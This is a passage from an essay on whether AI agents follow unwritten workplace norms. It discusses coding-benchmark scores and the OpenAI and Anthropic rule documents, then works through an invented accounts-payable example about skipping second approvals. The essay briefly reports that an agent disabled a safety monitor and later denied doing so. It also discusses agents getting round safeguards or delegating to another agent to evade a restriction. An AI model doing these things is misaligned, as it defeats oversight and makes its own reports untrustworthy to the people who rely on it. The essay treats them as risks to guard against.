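Later models face a stricter version of this test. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers build tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, test quality, whether the change stays within its scope, style, and codebase standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks and is more demanding. The table gives scores on both versions.

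| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The harder version separates the models more, with the gap between second and third place growing from 5.7 to 14.2 percentage points.

A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for everything they got right, so a model's overall score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. If the solutions that met all the essential criteria averaged 80%, Opus 5.5's score would mean that about 57% of its solutions met them. Cognition says that models struggle to "respect unstated constraints", and its experience with Devin makes that credible, but the overall score combines such failures with ordinary bugs and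 so doesn't measure how common they are.

The appropriateness study and the studies behind these results used different models and quite different norms, so together they don't show that models know norms but fail to act on them. A model may not know how a particular project names its tests. To separate knowing from acting, researchers would have to question a model about a project's customs and then watch the same model work there. If it described 90 of 100 customs correctly but followed only 60 of them during the work, at least 30 of its failures would be failures to apply what it knew, and reminding it of the customs should help a lot. If it could describe only 60, it would need better records or a maintainer who explains more.

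There is reason to expect some gap, because a question about a norm makes it clear that a norm is at stake, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to detect that without being told. The effect of asking in Persian suggests that such cues matter a good deal.

### What the developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both ask for more than literal obedience.

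OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. The revision added a default on following relevant social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists social and professional norms under "care", one of the five values. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

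In OpenAI's Model Spec, a *chain of command* settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what the developer allows. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines, but a user has to override user-level principles explicitly. So a custom that an agent has inferred from other people's behaviour can change how it applies a guideline, but shouldn't be enough to override anything stronger. For example, one of the stronger defaults is to approach questions objectively. A user can ask for a one-sided case, but the model shouldn't assume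 the user wants one.

The Spec tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and, according to Mowshowitz, to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". These passages are in tension, and a model can reconcile them mainly by asking the person. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

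Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It asks Claude, the company's model, to attend to unstated standards and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. At work, Claude is meant to act like a conscientious professional, who follows an organisation's policies within reasonable limits even when they seem mistaken, and objects through legitimate channels. When Claude meets an obstacle during a long task, it should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and it is better to report that the task can't be done as specified than to get round the safeguard.

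Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which take precedence over general helpfulness because, Anthropic says, they often contain knowledge or context that Claude lacks. The same could be true of many written policies. An agent that sees no point in a rule may not know about the problem that led to it.

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in such documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used each developer's own models as judges, which is a fair minimum standard because a model should at least satisfy its developer's other models. But a judge with the same blind spot as the tested model will miss the violation, so the real gaps could be larger. If models don't reliably follow their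 developers' written rules, there is little reason to expect them to reliably follow unwritten ones.

### A second approval for small payments

In an invented example, a company's policy requires a second person to approve every payment. An agent in the accounts department has access to last year's logs, which show a second approval for only 60 of the 1,000 payments under €200, but for 297 of the 300 larger ones. On Thursday the agent receives a €120 invoice for printer paper from a regular supplier, and the usual second approver is away until Monday.

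Whether the agent should follow the pattern in the logs and pay depends on why the approvals are missing. The agent can't tell that from the logs, even though a pattern this strong is unlikely to be carelessness and paying would please whoever wanted the paper.

| Why small payments lack a second approval | Copy the logs | Follow the policy | Follow it and report the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director allows it | Right, and quick | Needless delay every time | Needless delay until the director writes the exception down |
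| The approver agrees aloud and nobody records it | Drops a check that staff still make | Keeps the check | Keeps the check, and the records improve |
| Nobody responsible has noticed | Makes the lapse routine | Keeps the check for the agent's own payments only | The company can decide what it wants |

It is also unclear which payments the custom covers. Most small payments probably go to regular suppliers, so staff may be skipping approval because the payee is familiar, not because the sum is small. In either case, they would pay for the printer paper without approval. But they would do the same for a €120 invoice from a company nobody has heard of only if the custom depends on the sum, and a second look is most useful for an invoice like that.

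An agent that copies the custom also makes it easier to exploit. Suppose a fraudster sends 20 false invoices for €190 each, and a human clerk has a 10% chance of querying any one of them. The chance that all 20 get through is about 12%. But suppose the agent has learned that anything under €200 needs no second look. If each invoice looks normal on its own, the agent pays all 20, the company loses €3,800, and the fraudster can do it again.

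Following the policy avoids this, but if each approval takes two minutes, the 940 missing ones would have taken about 31 hours over the year. More seriously, an approver who has to click through hundreds of requests for printer paper may start approving the large ones just as quickly. Staff who find the agent slow may also pay small invoices themselves, leaving the company with neither an approval nor the agent's record of what happened.

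The third option is for the agent to request the approval, tell whoever needs the paper that it may be late, and write once, not with every invoice, to the person who owns the policy. The agent could report that 940 of last year's 1,000 payments under €200 had only one recorded approval, and ask whether the company wants an exception. It should write to someone who can change the rule, because the clerks who skip the approval can only confirm that they skip it. It should describe the pattern without naming people, since colleagues who think the agent informs on them will stop telling it things.

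This is the same approach as obeying the traffic code while asking the authority to change it. Changing the traffic code is slow, but a finance director can add "over €200" to a policy the same afternoon, so reporting a gap between rule and practice is much more attractive in an office than on the road.

Both developers' documents seem to favour following the approval policy. Anthropic's conscientious professional follows the policy and raises the objection. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a clerk who tells the agent to skip the approval can't lift a restriction the company put in the agent's own instructions. The case is less clear if the agent only found the policy on a shared drive, because the policy and the logs are then both evidence of what the company wants. Under the Spec, models also shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating, so the agent shouldn't have another agent supply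 the second approval, and a second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake anyway.

Reporting only works if the agent tells the truth, which it may not. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. The accounts department should therefore keep payment logs that the agent can't edit.

Several facts would change what the agent ought to do about the €120:

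- If the finance director has already approved the exception in an email, the agent should pay. There is no longer a conflict, only a policy document that is out of date.
- If staff get their second approval aloud, the agent should find out who gives it and ask that person, by phone if necessary.
- If the second approval is a condition set by a bank, an insurer or a regulator, the director can't waive it informally, and an answer of "don't worry about it" doesn't settle the matter.
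- If a delay would do real harm, for instance because the invoice is for a repair to the heating in a care home, the agent should look for a deputy who can approve it today, not wait until Monday.
- If the agent has taken over the whole process, the old custom may no longer be safe. When one employee ordered the paper and another paid for it, two people had seen the invoice even without a formal second approval. If the agent now does both jobs, skipping the approval means that no person has seen it at all.
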